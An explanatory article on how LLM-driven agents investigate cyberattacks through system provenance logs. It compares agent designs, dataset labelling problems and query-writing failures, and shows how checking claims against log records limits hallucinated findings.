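# LLM agents that investigate attacks through system provenance logs, and how checking claims against the records limits hallucination

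## What system provenance logs record and how investigators use them

A system provenance log records what each process on a computer did and when, including which files it opened, which other processes it started and which network addresses it contacted. After a suspected intrusion, security analysts search these logs to work out how the attacker got in and what happened next. The work is slow because almost all of the records describe ordinary activity. Since 2025, researchers have built agents driven by large language models that take over much of this work. An agent searches the log, uses the results to decide what to look up next, and finally writes an account of the attack. Language models also make things up, and an invented connection in an incident report can send a response team to the wrong machine. Designers therefore have their agents check claims against the stored records.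 How well this check works depends on what the records contain.

### Events and the graph they form

*LLM-driven Provenance Forensics for Threat Investigation and Detection* (Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, 2025) defines a provenance log as a sequence of events (u, v, r, t), meaning that entity u acts on entity v by relation r at time t. An entity is a process (a running program), a file or a network connection. Entities have attributes, such as a file path, an IP address or the command line that started a process.

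The seven-event log below is invented for illustration. It follows a real case that *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports from the security operations centre of a large internet company. In the log, aria2c.exe is a download tool, 7z.exe unpacks archives, cmd.exe is the Windows command shell and python.exe runs scripts.

| Event | Time | Acting entity (u) | Relation (r) | Entity acted on (v) |
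|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 14:02:11 | aria2c.exe | connects to | 203.0.113.7 |
| e2 | 14:02:38 | aria2c.exe | writes | Revit.zip |
| e3 | 14:05:02 | 7z.exe | reads | Revit.zip |
| e4 | 14:05:03 | 7z.exe | writes | notes.md |
| e5 | 14:06:00 | backup.exe | reads | Revit.zip (routine) |
| e6 | 14:07:26 | cmd.exe | renames | notes.md to domains.py |
| e7 | 14:07:41 | python.exe, command line "python.exe domains.py" | connects to | 198.51.100.20 (the alert) |

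A provenance graph represents each entity in the log as a node and each event as an edge labeled with its relation and time. The seven events give ten nodes: five processes, three file names and two addresses.

For tracing, each arrow must follow the direction of influence, which can differ from the direction of the action. When 7z.exe reads Revit.zip, content moves from the file into the process, so the arrow runs from Revit.zip to 7z.exe. For a write, the arrow runs from the process to the file. A network connection can carry data in both directions. Li and colleagues store events by direction of influence from the start, recording the source, sink, relationship and timestamp.

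Event e6 doesn't fit the scheme well, because a rename involves a process and two file names, while (u, v, r, t) has room for only two entities. One solution is to split the event into two edges, from notes.md to cmd.exe and from cmd.exe to domains.py. *Scalable Transparency Architecture for Research Collaboration (STARC)* (Griffith, Kong and colleagues, 2020) describes another, which engineers adopted for a US defence research programme. It makes the event itself a node, linked to every entity the event touched. Converting such a graph back into one where each edge joins two entities may lose detail.

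### Tracing backward from an alert

An investigation starts from an alert, an event that a monitoring system has marked as suspicious. Investigators use backward tracing to look for its causes. The search starts with an entity x and a time t, and collects every event before t in which another entity influenced x. It then repeats this step for each event, with the event's source as the new x and its time as the new t. Later events are excluded because a file that a process read at noon cannot explain what the process did at eleven. The search ends when it reaches a plausible point of entry, such as a download from an outside address. The method goes back to BackTracker, a tool that Samuel King and Peter Chen published in 2003.

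For e7, the alert concerns python.exe at 14:07:41, so strict tracing searches for anything earlier that flowed into python.exe: a file it read, a process that launched it, or data it received. The log records none of these, so the trace cannot take a first step. In the graph, python.exe and 198.51.100.20 connect only to each other, and the other eight nodes form a separate connected group.

A real log would usually also record what launched python.exe, but that may not help. In the case Li and colleagues describe, strict tracing leads back only to benign processes such as Explorer.exe, the Windows desktop program.

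Suppose instead that the log had an eighth record, in which python.exe reads domains.py at 14:07:40. The trace would then reach 203.0.113.7, the likely origin of the attack. The file domains.py was renamed from notes.md (e6), which 7z.exe wrote (e4) a second after reading Revit.zip (e3). Before that, aria2c.exe had connected to 203.0.113.7 (e1) and then written Revit.zip (e2). The trace would not include backup.exe, because e5 carried data out of Revit.zip, not into it.

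An analyst with only the seven events could still continue the investigation past python.exe. The command line in e7 contains the name domains.py, and searching for that name finds e6. But the name is only text in an attribute field, so the analyst has to infer that python.exe ran the file that cmd.exe had renamed 15 seconds earlier. This is a good inference, but it could be wrong if another folder contained a second file called domains.py. SherAgent, the investigation agent that Li and colleagues built, makes inferences of this kind.

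Investigators often have too many edges to follow. In an example from Griffith and colleagues, a process reads 100 files and then writes one. An ordinary log shows only that the output may depend on any of the 100, even if the program used just the 10th and the 97th. A backward trace has to follow all 100, each with its own history. Browsers, backup programs and system services constantly behave this way. Forward tracing has the same problem. A trace from Revit.zip reaches backup.exe through e5 and then includes everything backup.exe wrote afterwards. Researchers call this growth in candidate causes and effects dependency explosion.

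Attacks are much smaller than the graphs around them. In a sample of 596 alerts, Li and colleagues found that most attack chains had 3 to 10 steps. They also counted the nodes that earlier investigation tools analysed on the alerts those tools solved. ATLAS, which learns to pick out attack-related entities, analysed 9,389 nodes and kept 1,918 in its result. OCR-APT, which combines anomaly detection with a language model that writes the report, analysed 10,292 and kept 1,168. Both counts make the tools look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude every node that the tool scored as less suspicious than the attacker's true point of entry.

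The gap in front of python.exe is a broken chain, an attack path that nobody can follow in the log because a record or a field is missing. Logging software drops or merges file reads and writes to save space, some devices produce no records, and attackers erase evidence. Li and colleagues report omissions in 11.4% of the cases they handled. They also tested DepImpact, a tool that traces backward and weights each dependency by its likely relevance. It found the point of entry in all 50 cases with complete logs and in none of the 125 cases with gaps. The test counted a result as successful even when DepImpact named wrong entry points alongside the right one.

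### Manual queries and detectors

Before LLM agents, analysts filled such gaps by hand. They wrote database queries, read command lines and file paths for hints, loosened a search condition when a query returned nothing, and looked in the parent folder when a file name gave no useful lead. According to Li and colleagues, who surveyed ten practitioners, one high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes to handle. Even after automatic filtering, the centre they studied had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. Two hundred of them would take 33 to 67 hours.

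Provenance-based detectors narrow the search for an attack but do not give an account of it. Most current ones train a model on a period of benign activity and flag whatever departs from it, and many reportedly achieve near-perfect accuracy on public benchmarks. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, sort detectors by the form of their output. Some give a single score for a whole graph, which leaves an analyst with nothing specific to look up. Others list suspicious nodes without the links or the order between them. The most helpful return a connected subgraph, but an analyst still has to separate benign edges from malicious ones and work out the sequence. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between such output and a readable narrative the "semantic gap". In the example log, a detector that flagged python.exe and domains.py would not answer the question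 that e7 had already raised.

Outside the benchmarks, alert volume is another problem. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, ran five detectors on industrial data, including logs from a cloud server that attackers had hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. One detector, NodLink, caught about 27,200 malicious nodes (86%) but also raised about 39,800 false alarms, leaving an analyst with far too much to read. Its correct alerts covered only 112 distinct entities, because the same few programs ran repeatedly and each run created a new node. ORTHRUS, a detector built to give short and precise alerts, flagged only 9 of about 31,700 malicious nodes, with 9 false alarms, so an analyst would still have to find nearly the whole attack.

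### Language models as investigators

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a given text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. Software gives the model the alert, the model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, who built an agent system called ProvSEEK, represent an investigation as a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, a_T⟩. Each action is one structured operation, such as planning, retrieving data or correlating findings. The agent can revise the sequence as it goes, so a₂ may depend on the result of a₁.

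A tool call is one such action. The model has no direct access to the database, so it writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a search function and the value "domains.py". Ordinary software runs the search and returns the matching rows as text. On the example log, this call would return e6, and also e7 if the search covers command lines. Although the rows come from the log, the model writes every sentence about them.

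Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its next action or its answer. After e7, the model might write, "python.exe ran a script, so find out what created the script." Writing out the steps gives the model intermediate results to build on and an analyst something to inspect, which is why Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu have ProvSEEK produce them along with each result. A step can be wrong even when every record in it exists, as in "backup.exe read Revit.zip, so backup.exe belongs to the attack."

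Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model text from documents outside its training data. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then adds the passages closest to the current question to the model's input. Investigation agents use this mainly on threat reports, which are written accounts of known attackers' tools and methods, to find file names and addresses to look for. These reports describe attacks on other victims, so the agent has to check the log to learn whether the same files exist on the machine it is investigating. Putting the log itself into the model's input works badly. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu point out that a provenance query can match millions of events, far more than the input can hold, and that cutting the results to fit may remove the one dependency the investigation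 needs.

In this setting, a hallucination is an entity, event or link that the model states as fact but the available records do not support. "aria2c.exe also downloaded loader.dll" would be a plain case. "python.exe read domains.py at 14:07:40" is less obvious. A read like this very probably happened, but no record contains it, so an agent that reports it as a logged event is hallucinating. The agent can avoid this by presenting the read as an inference from the command line and leaving out the made-up time.

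### The DARPA datasets and their labels

Much of the published evidence on these systems rests on a few related datasets from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its Transparent Computing programme aimed to record detailed provenance and detect long, stealthy intrusions in it. The programme held five exercises, called engagements, in which an attacking team broke into machines while research groups recorded what happened. Griffith and colleagues date Engagement 3 (E3) to 2–13 April 2018 and Engagement 5 (E5) to 7–17 May 2019.

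Each dataset is named after the system that recorded it. CADETS recorded activity on FreeBSD, THEIA on Linux, and ClearScope on Android. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu chose these three for ProvSEEK because earlier detectors had performed poorly on them.

In E3, scripted benign activity ran throughout and the attackers worked roughly nine to five on weekdays. E5 was larger, with three hosts for each recording system. The organisers also deliberately broke the chains in E5 by adding five machines with no recording, which the attackers could pass through. E5 also produced more data. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) used 28.3 GB of THEIA logs from E3 and 295.8 GB from E5.

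DARPA supplied a report by the attacking team rather than marking individual events as malicious or benign, so researchers had to label the attacks themselves. The report included indicators of compromise (file names, addresses and other concrete traces) that "should be (but are not always) present in the data", according to *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018). Keromytis, the programme's manager, also called the data "practically guaranteed to be imperfect". *MAGIC* (2023), which describes DARPA's document as "practically unreadable", made its labels by extracting the names of processes, files and network flows from the logs and picking out the key attack entities from the report.

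Several groups then used rules to extend the labels to more nodes. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes three of these rules. The neighbourhood rule marks every node within two steps of a known attack node, the batch rule marks everything that shares a time slice or batch with the attack, and the source rule marks every descendant of the node where the attack began. In *Orthrus*, Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025) instead labelled the nodes by hand and compared the counts.

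| Dataset | Nodes in test set | Hand labels | Neighbourhood rule | Batch rule | Source rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 268,153 | 68 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 |
| E3 THEIA | 699,295 | 118 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 |
| E3 ClearScope | 111,394 | 41 | 32,451 | 8,727 | 2,750 |
| E5 CADETS | 3,111,378 | 123 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 |
| E5 THEIA | 747,452 | 69 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 |
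| E5 ClearScope | 150,725 | 51 | 48,488 | 8,636 | 1,020 |

For CADETS in DARPA's E5 data, the batch rule labels 717,783 nodes as malicious, or 23% of the test set, while hand labelling found 123. A system evaluated with the batch rule's labels could flag hundreds of thousands of innocent nodes and still score well. Precision figures on DARPA data therefore mean little unless the reader knows which labels were used.

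The hand labels are also incomplete. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared them with DARPA's report and another set of labels, and found that they missed several documented attacks, including a phishing email with an executable attachment in the THEIA data from E3. It added 21 nodes to the labels: 11 for THEIA in E3, 8 for ClearScope in E3 and 2 for ClearScope in E5. A system scored against the older labels would have been penalized for correctly reporting any of these nodes.

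It is also unclear how closely the data resemble activity on a working computer. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) observe in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* that experimenters usually focus on the realism of the attacks, which make up a small share of the records, and know little about the rest. Xiao and colleagues measured, for each process, the share of records unlike anything in earlier logs. In E3, that share was below 20% for more than 96% of processes. On a real host, it was below 20% for only about 65% of processes, and for roughly a fifth of processes every record was new. An investigator who treats unfamiliar records as suspicious will therefore have an easier time on the DARPA machines than on a real host.

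### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Papers in this field use "ground truth" for two different things. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu write that ProvSEEK ties each claim to ground truth, meaning the stored log records, which the agent can query any number of times. In Bilot and Pasquier's phrase "ground truth nodes", the term refers to the attack labels, which mark what belongs to the attack. Only the people scoring an agent under test can see these labels.

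The attacking team's report can describe actions that no recorder captured, as DARPA warned, and the log can hold attack records that no label covers, as the 21 added nodes show. An agent can therefore make claims that match the log perfectly and still score badly against the labels, or name a labelled entity correctly by guessing. In the example, a query for e5 will confirm that backup.exe read Revit.zip at 14:06:00, but no query would return the word "routine", which is a label in the table.

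## How the agent plans an investigation and asks for more evidence

An investigation agent can't plan all its searches in advance. In the example log, it would have no reason to look for notes.md before finding the rename in e6. Published agents therefore plan a few steps, search, and plan again. They differ mostly in how much of the planning the language model does.

### ProvSEEK's planner and tools

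Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu describe ProvSEEK (August 2025) as the first agent framework for provenance analysis. An investigation begins with a query q, either an analyst's question or an indicator of compromise from a threat report. A language model acts as the planner and turns q into the actions a₁ to a_T. After each action aₜ, software matches the result to a set of specific events in the log, Lₜ. The final explanation is a function of these sets, X = f(L₁, …, L_T), and consists of an annotated part of the log and a written summary.

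The formula shows that the investigation depends heavily on the plan. If no action queries domains.py, none of the sets will contain the rename, and the agent would have to make up any account of where the script came from.

The work passes through six stages. An extraction agent searches threat reports for names and addresses worth looking up. A planning agent breaks the question into steps and picks a tool for each. A retrieval engine runs the database queries, and an investigation agent connects the results, for example by linking a process to the files it wrote. A safety agent reviews the planned actions and the conclusions, and can rewrite an output or attach a caveat. A summary agent writes the account for the analyst. Much of the difference between these agents is in their prompts, which describe the model as, for example, a forensics analyst or a safety auditor.

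The agents share ten tools. "CTI" in the table stands for cyber threat intelligence, which here means threat reports.

| Purpose | Tool | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Provenance SQL Explorer | Runs database queries over the log |
| Finding evidence | Artifact Lookup | Searches for a given process, file or IP address |
| Finding evidence | Event Lookup Resolver | Retrieves the events of a given process |
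| Finding evidence | Type-Aware Correlator | Links entities into chains, such as a process to a file |
| Planning | CTI Retriever | Finds relevant passages in threat reports |
| Planning | Plan Generator | Breaks a question into steps |
| Planning | Plan Validator | Checks the form and scope of planned queries |
| Planning | Follow-up Planner | Writes new queries when the evidence has gaps |
| Oversight | Safety Checker | Reviews the reasoning and enforces limits |
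| Oversight | Confidence Validator | Flags incomplete or speculative summaries |

The planner requests a search by filling in a command with a database, a type of artifact and a label. For the script in the example, the type would be "file" and the label "domains.py".

Threat reports can give the agent a lead that the log alone would not. Suppose a report says that the operators of 198.51.100.20, the address in the alert, deliver their malware in an archive called Revit.zip. A search for that name would find e2 directly, despite the gap before python.exe. But Revit is a popular program for designing buildings, so the search could also find a harmless Revit.zip. The agent would still need e3, e4 and e6 to connect the archive to the alert.

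When the results leave a gap, the follow-up planner proposes further searches. In an example from Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, the agent has linked a process to a file but hasn't found which addresses were involved. The planner might then suggest looking up network connections, examining sibling processes (those with the same parent), or going back to the threat reports. ProvSEEK turns each proposal into a tool call for a named file, process or address, which keeps the model from answering with a vague plan to "investigate network activity".

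Every agent in ProvSEEK also has a maximum number of steps. The follow-up agent gets more steps only if an earlier output explicitly recommends deeper probing. This saves effort on simple questions, but it depends on the model to identify missing evidence. If an agent traces python.exe back to a harmless desktop program and stops investigating too soon, it won't recommend deeper probing, so the follow-up agent won't get the extra steps it needs.

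It's hard to tell how much the follow-up planner contributes. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu compared ProvSEEK with a simpler agent without investigation or follow-up tools, and ProvSEEK scored higher on all six DARPA datasets. But ProvSEEK also had specialised roles and tighter constraints on its searches, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of the follow-ups.

### SherAgent's investigation tree

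SherAgent, from July 2026, keeps the investigation in a tree rather than a list of past actions, which wouldn't show which leads the agent passed over. Each edge includes details such as the command line and the full file path. Unexplored branches are tagged New, the branch under investigation is tagged Tracing, and finished branches are tagged Used. The model receives the tree as part of its input, so it doesn't have to work out the state of the investigation from a long transcript.

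In each round, the model fills in a query template for the branch it is tracing. It reads the returned events and selects up to three that could advance the investigation, which become New branches of the tree. Then it reviews the whole tree, removes branches without a sound causal link, and either ends the investigation or picks another New branch.

Li and colleagues chose the limit of three events by experiment. Keeping only one made the selection more accurate but required more queries, because a single search can return several useful operations on the same file, such as its creation and a later copy. Allowing more than three made the selection worse and saved no queries.

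The tree is most useful when a sensible line of inquiry turns up nothing suspicious. In the real case behind the example log, SherAgent first looked for the process that had started python.exe. It found that the code editor Windsurf had started PowerShell, a Windows command shell, which had started python.exe. This was ordinary activity, so SherAgent stopped following parent processes, went back to the command line of python.exe, and opened a new branch for the script named there.

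The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Li and colleagues sorted the investigation reports since December 2025 into five kinds of entry:

- file download
- exploitation of a vulnerability
- brute force, which means guessing passwords until one works
- remote execution through security software on the machine
- supply chain poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with software before it reaches the victim

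They then wrote success conditions for each kind. A file download meets a condition if a browser or download tool created the file and the log gives the matching URL. It also meets one if a program that can transfer files over a network, such as a chat app, created the file, or if the file came from a removable drive. SherAgent writes its report once the evidence meets one condition. Until then, it keeps working through the New branches, and if it runs out of them, it records a failure.

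Chat apps routinely create harmless files, so meeting the condition shows only that this file could have arrived from outside. The agent needs evidence from the other branches to show that it is the file behind the alert.

### The loop on the example log

An agent built like SherAgent could investigate the seven-event log starting from the alert, e7, in which python.exe connects to 198.51.100.20. Its first plan could have two actions, with a₁ looking for the process that started python.exe and a₂ looking for whatever started that process.

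The search in a₁ returns nothing, so a₂ has no process to look for. The agent rereads e7, finds domains.py in the command line, and replaces a₂ with a search for that file.

| Action | Search | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | What started python.exe? | No records | Stop following parent processes and search for the script |
| a₂ (revised) | Which events name domains.py as a file? | e6: cmd.exe renamed notes.md to domains.py | Trace notes.md |
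| a₃ | What wrote notes.md? | e4: 7z.exe | Find out what 7z.exe was unpacking |
| a₄ | What had 7z.exe read by then? | e3: Revit.zip | Trace Revit.zip |
| a₅ | Which events involve Revit.zip? | e2, e3 and e5 | Keep e2, in which aria2c.exe wrote the archive |
| a₆ | Where had aria2c.exe connected? | e1: 203.0.113.7 | Stop and report a file download |

At a₅, the agent ignores e3 because the tree already contains it, and drops e5 because it only carried data out of the archive. The agent could stop there under SherAgent's conditions, because although the log has no URL for the download, aria2c.exe can transfer files over a network, which satisfies the alternative condition. The last search adds the address that a response team would want to block.

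The link between domains.py and python.exe is still an inference, and SherAgent would label that edge a "potential correlation". The log shows aria2c.exe connecting to 203.0.113.7 and writing Revit.zip 27 seconds later, but it doesn't show that the archive's contents came from that address.

### ProvAgent's division of labour

ProvSEEK assigns its agents to different stages of an investigation, while SherAgent has one model repeat the same steps each round. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing a lead from accepting it.

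ProvAgent also produces its own alerts. A graph model learns how entities with a given name normally behave and flags those that behave like something else, such as a process named after the web server nginx that acts like the file-search tool find. Four language model agents then investigate the alerts and share one store of findings.

The Analyst decides whether an alert is malicious by looking up harmless entities that have the same name as the suspect, and harmless ones that behave similarly, and comparing them with it. For each suspect the Analyst confirms, the Investigator works out what happened around it and proposes neighbouring processes, files and connections as new leads. These go back to the Analyst, and only the ones it accepts become part of the findings.

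When this expansion ends, the Leader tries to arrange the findings into a kill chain, a standard sequence of attack stages that runs from the first break-in to goals such as stealing data. If the chain has a gap, the Leader asks the other agents for the missing evidence. For example, if the attacker moved to a second machine and nothing explains how they got the password, it asks the agents to look for credential theft. A Reporter then writes up the result. In one attack in the DARPA CADETS data, the detector had found three of seven indicators of compromise, and the investigation found the other four.

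An investigation ends when the findings form a coherent kill chain with no gaps left to pursue, or when the agents have tested every hypothesis without confirming anything new. If the leads run out and the findings still don't form a chain, the Leader treats them as false positives. SherAgent would instead record a failure, so an analyst would at least know the alert remains unexplained.

An investigation divided among several agents can still get out of control if the agent that checks the findings accepts too many of them. When Yan and colleagues removed one of the Analyst's two lookups, the investigation still finished, but it never finished when they removed both. Real logs are full of odd but harmless activity, and without normal examples for comparison, the Analyst kept confirming whatever the Investigator proposed. Each confirmation produced more leads, and the search used up its computing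 resources before the Leader could intervene.

### Free planning and fixed procedure

The operations centre that worked with Li and colleagues already had an LLM agent. Its prompt stated the goal, listed the same five kinds of entry and prohibited speculation, but let the model choose its own searches. The agent began the python.exe case well, recognising that python.exe had run a script and looking for the file. But its searches returned every field of every record, and it overlooked the command line that showed the rename. After that it searched without direction until it failed.

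This kind of drift also made the agent inefficient and inconsistent. It averaged 13 queries per case and 46 nodes per query, or roughly 600 nodes, while SherAgent analysed about 136. Three runs on the same case agreed 66.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for SherAgent, and some of the older agent's agreement came from failing the same way each time. Li and colleagues also tried the older agent with three other language models, but none raised its success rate.

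*Minos* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several designers with SherAgent, has a planner that guesses what the attacker did earlier and requests matching events. If a search would return more than 50 events, the software sends it back to the planner to narrow. Other agents debate whether each event belongs to the attack, and a memory agent keeps a running summary and a list of the attack stages found so far. The investigation ends when the list includes the initial break-in, when 20 rounds in a row add nothing, or after 75 rounds.

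Wang and colleagues compared Minos with a single agent that planned freely, using the same model (GPT-5.2) and the same tools for searching the log and the threat reports. Across 14 attacks, the single agent found 40% of the attack events on average, and only 15% of the events it reported belonged to the attack. Minos found 92% of the attack events, and 64% of the events it reported belonged to the attack. On some datasets the single agent reached its input limit and stopped early. On others it mistook a harmless event for part of the attack and kept building on the mistake, so it reported up to 200 events for attacks that had 8 to 44.

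Minos differs from the single agent in several ways, so this result can't be attributed to planning alone. In a more specific test, Wang and colleagues removed only the list of attack stages. The share of attack events found rose slightly, to 94%, but the share of reported events that belonged to the attack fell from 64% to 28%, and the average result grew from 35 events to 98. Without the list, the agent no longer had a good way to tell when it had moved on to events outside the attack.

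The same list can make Minos end a search too soon. In one of the CADETS attacks, the attacker used a technique that fits several stages, and Minos wrongly concluded that it had reached the beginning of the attack. It found six of the eight events. Minos was most precise on attacks from Aurora, an automated attack generator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how strictly those attacks follow the standard order of stages, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

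SherAgent's procedure has similar limits. If an attacker gets in by a sixth route, the evidence can't meet any of the written conditions, and the investigation will fail even if the right events are in the tree. Its rules for widening a search can also make evidence harder to find. In one case, SherAgent couldn't find the source of a script, so it searched the parent folder, as its instructions suggested. The folder was full of temporary files, and their records buried the archive it was looking for. Li and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of rules can cover every such situation.

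Yan and colleagues expect ProvAgent's kill chain to work poorly on attacks that reorder or blur the usual stages, for instance when an attacker secures long-term access first. This is plausible, and discarding findings that don't fit the chain would make the problem worse. But there is less evidence for this risk than for drift, which appears in several experiments. The case against fixed procedures rests on a few failures and the designers' own reasoning. None of these systems' investigation tests used attacks chosen to break the expected pattern, so nobody knows how much worse a fixed procedure does on a truly new attack.

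### The Oslo workflow study

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a procedure that tightly restricts what the model can do. They used two 30-minute sets of logs from the same web server, one covering a period when an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in, and one containing no known attack. For both sets, they made up an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

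Each run began with a summary of the network log, with event counts and the most frequent alerts and addresses. An investigator model then chose up to four ready-made queries, could add one of its own, and had to run a keyword search over the login and system logs. A second call to the same model summarised the results. A third call returned either a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or a request for more evidence. The software allowed at most two passes through this loop. In the baseline, the alert and the opening summary went straight to the verdict step. Four models did 100 runs on each set of logs, with and without the workflow.

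| Model | Attack logs: correct, baseline | Attack logs: correct, workflow | Benign logs: correct, baseline | Benign logs: correct, workflow | Benign logs: runs with a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

The workflow raised the average on the attack logs from zero to about 93%, and it returned a malicious verdict in only 2 of 400 runs on the benign logs. Gemma had a perfect baseline score on the benign logs only because it answered "benign" every time on both sets.

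The baseline scores of zero make the models look worse than they were. The table in Eilertsen and colleagues' paper shows that the models answered "uncertain" in 264 of the 400 baseline runs, although the text says they wrongly classified the attack as benign. "Uncertain" is a sensible answer for a model with a vague alert and no way to search the logs. Only the workflow could search them, but Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* presented the study as a comparison of models given "the same data" and concluded that structure made almost all the difference. The study shows that looking at evidence helps a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a fixed plan works better than a free one. The single-agent test of Minos is better evidence on that question because both sides could search.

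The investigator's prompt also made the attack easier to find, because it listed behaviours to look for, including repeated login failures and scanning, and the attack consisted largely of these. All the attack runs used the same half hour of logs, so the 93% measures how reliably the models recognise one attack, not what share of attacks they would catch.

Requesting more evidence does not always resolve an agent's uncertainty. On the benign logs, GPT-5-mini requested more evidence in 98 of 100 runs but still ended with "uncertain" in all 100.

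### When another round helps

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, compared five ways of organising an investigation. They had GPT-4.1 decide whether to dismiss each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, or pass it to an analyst. The model could search security logs and alerts, but not a provenance graph. The simplest method, which made up to three tool calls and then answered, did best overall but dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. ReAct, a common agent loop in which the model chooses each search after reading the last result, could make five calls and did worse.

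The extra searches often returned no records, and the model treated this as evidence that nothing was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, they performed about equally well, with the simple method escalating 85 and ReAct 79.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which has stricter rules for requesting more evidence. One agent searches within a fixed budget per round and must give a verdict when the budget runs out. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A third agent judges the case and can order another round only if it names the missing evidence. A search that finds nothing is not enough to dismiss an alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts,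 slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. These results may not apply to other attacks, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning.

Full attack investigations remain much harder. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models three leads per case, only one of which came from the attack, and let them choose their own follow-up searches. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could support, and cited enough in their reports to support 25.0%. Part of the difficulty is that, even with complete logs, 70.1% of the actions needed at least two records. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, while another shows which program process 4312 was. An agent that stops at the first match will therefore often find the right event without being able to identify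 the program responsible.

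## How the agent's questions become database queries

An investigation plan consists of questions such as "What wrote notes.md?" The agent has to turn each one into a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The model then reads only the records that the query returns.

### Why the whole log doesn't fit

The simplest design puts the log directly into the model's input, without queries, but the model can miss evidence if the whole log doesn't fit. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on 3,694 network and login records from one malware infection. Six models each received as many records as fitted, starting with the earliest, and answered eight questions about the attack. Claude Sonnet 4 found half of the reference answers from 158 records, and all of them when it instead received summaries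 produced by ready-made queries. Four GPT models found 38% from 22 records each, compared with 56% to 69% from the summaries. From the raw records, all six models identified the victim's computer, which appeared early, but none found the attacker's domains or servers, which appeared only later.

The test was harsh and covered only one small case. The four GPT models received the same number of records even though their input limits differ, so a common cap probably applied. Records from around the time of the first warning would have been more useful than the earliest ones, but selecting them would already require a query. Longer inputs won't solve the problem, because the 28.3 GB of THEIA logs from DARPA's E3 exercise come to roughly 7 billion tokens, the units in which models read text, at about four characters per token.

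Extra text can also make answers worse even when it fits in the model's context window. Across 17 malware cases, Cadet and colleagues' software normally retrieved the seven summaries closest to each question. Doubling that to 14 lowered GPT-4o from 69% to 64% of the reference answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 94%.

### Letting the model write SQL

A model that writes its own query may produce one that doesn't run, for example because it made up a column name. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) addresses this in the prompt. Its instructions for KQL, a Microsoft query language for security logs, include "Never invent new tables, columns, or values." One version also tells the model to ignore any part of a question that refers to a field the database lacks. This keeps the query valid, but it can change the question. If the database has no field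 for the type of drive, "Which files did python.exe open from a USB stick?" becomes "Which files did python.exe open?", and the results don't show that the question changed.

*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) gives the model more help. For each of two commercial log platforms, it supplies the permitted keywords and field names, excerpts from the official documentation, and existing queries for similar questions. With this help, 88% of the queries ran without changes, though a query that runs can still return the wrong records.

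Some queries return far too many records. On a developer's computer, a search for "python" could match thousands of harmless scripts. Other queries return nothing because a condition is slightly too strict. If the log stores full paths, a search for a file whose name equals "domains.py" will miss C:\Temp\domains.py. The model would get the same empty result if the file had never existed, and the alert tests by Tsegai and colleagues showed how readily a model takes such a result as a sign that nothing is wrong.

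Some designers limit the size of the results. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents that write SQL over 57 log tables, caps both the rows and the characters that a query can return. This prevents an overflow, but the model never sees results beyond the cap. Eilertsen and colleagues, whose workflow relies mainly on ready-made queries, set an even tighter limit on the one query that the model may write itself in each pass. Their software accepts it only if it reads from a single table, stays within the time window and returns at most five rows. In one example they print, the model asked for all network records in a half-hour window, sorted by time. The query satisfied every rule and returned the first five records. The model described it as a quick sample, which is a reasonable purpose, but it used up the only query the model could write in that pass.

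Li and colleagues examined by hand nearly 200 cases in which the operations centre's older agent, which wrote its own SQL, had failed. An analyst could have solved many of them. Loose text matching often returned masses of irrelevant records, and the model then overlooked the important one or followed a wrong lead. In other cases it searched in an unhelpful direction or set unreasonable conditions. When a query returned nothing useful, the model rarely improved it. It also misjudged the evidence at the end, sometimes treating harmless activity as malicious and sometimes missing the attack. Other cases could not have been solved by any query, for instance because the centre had already deleted the records.

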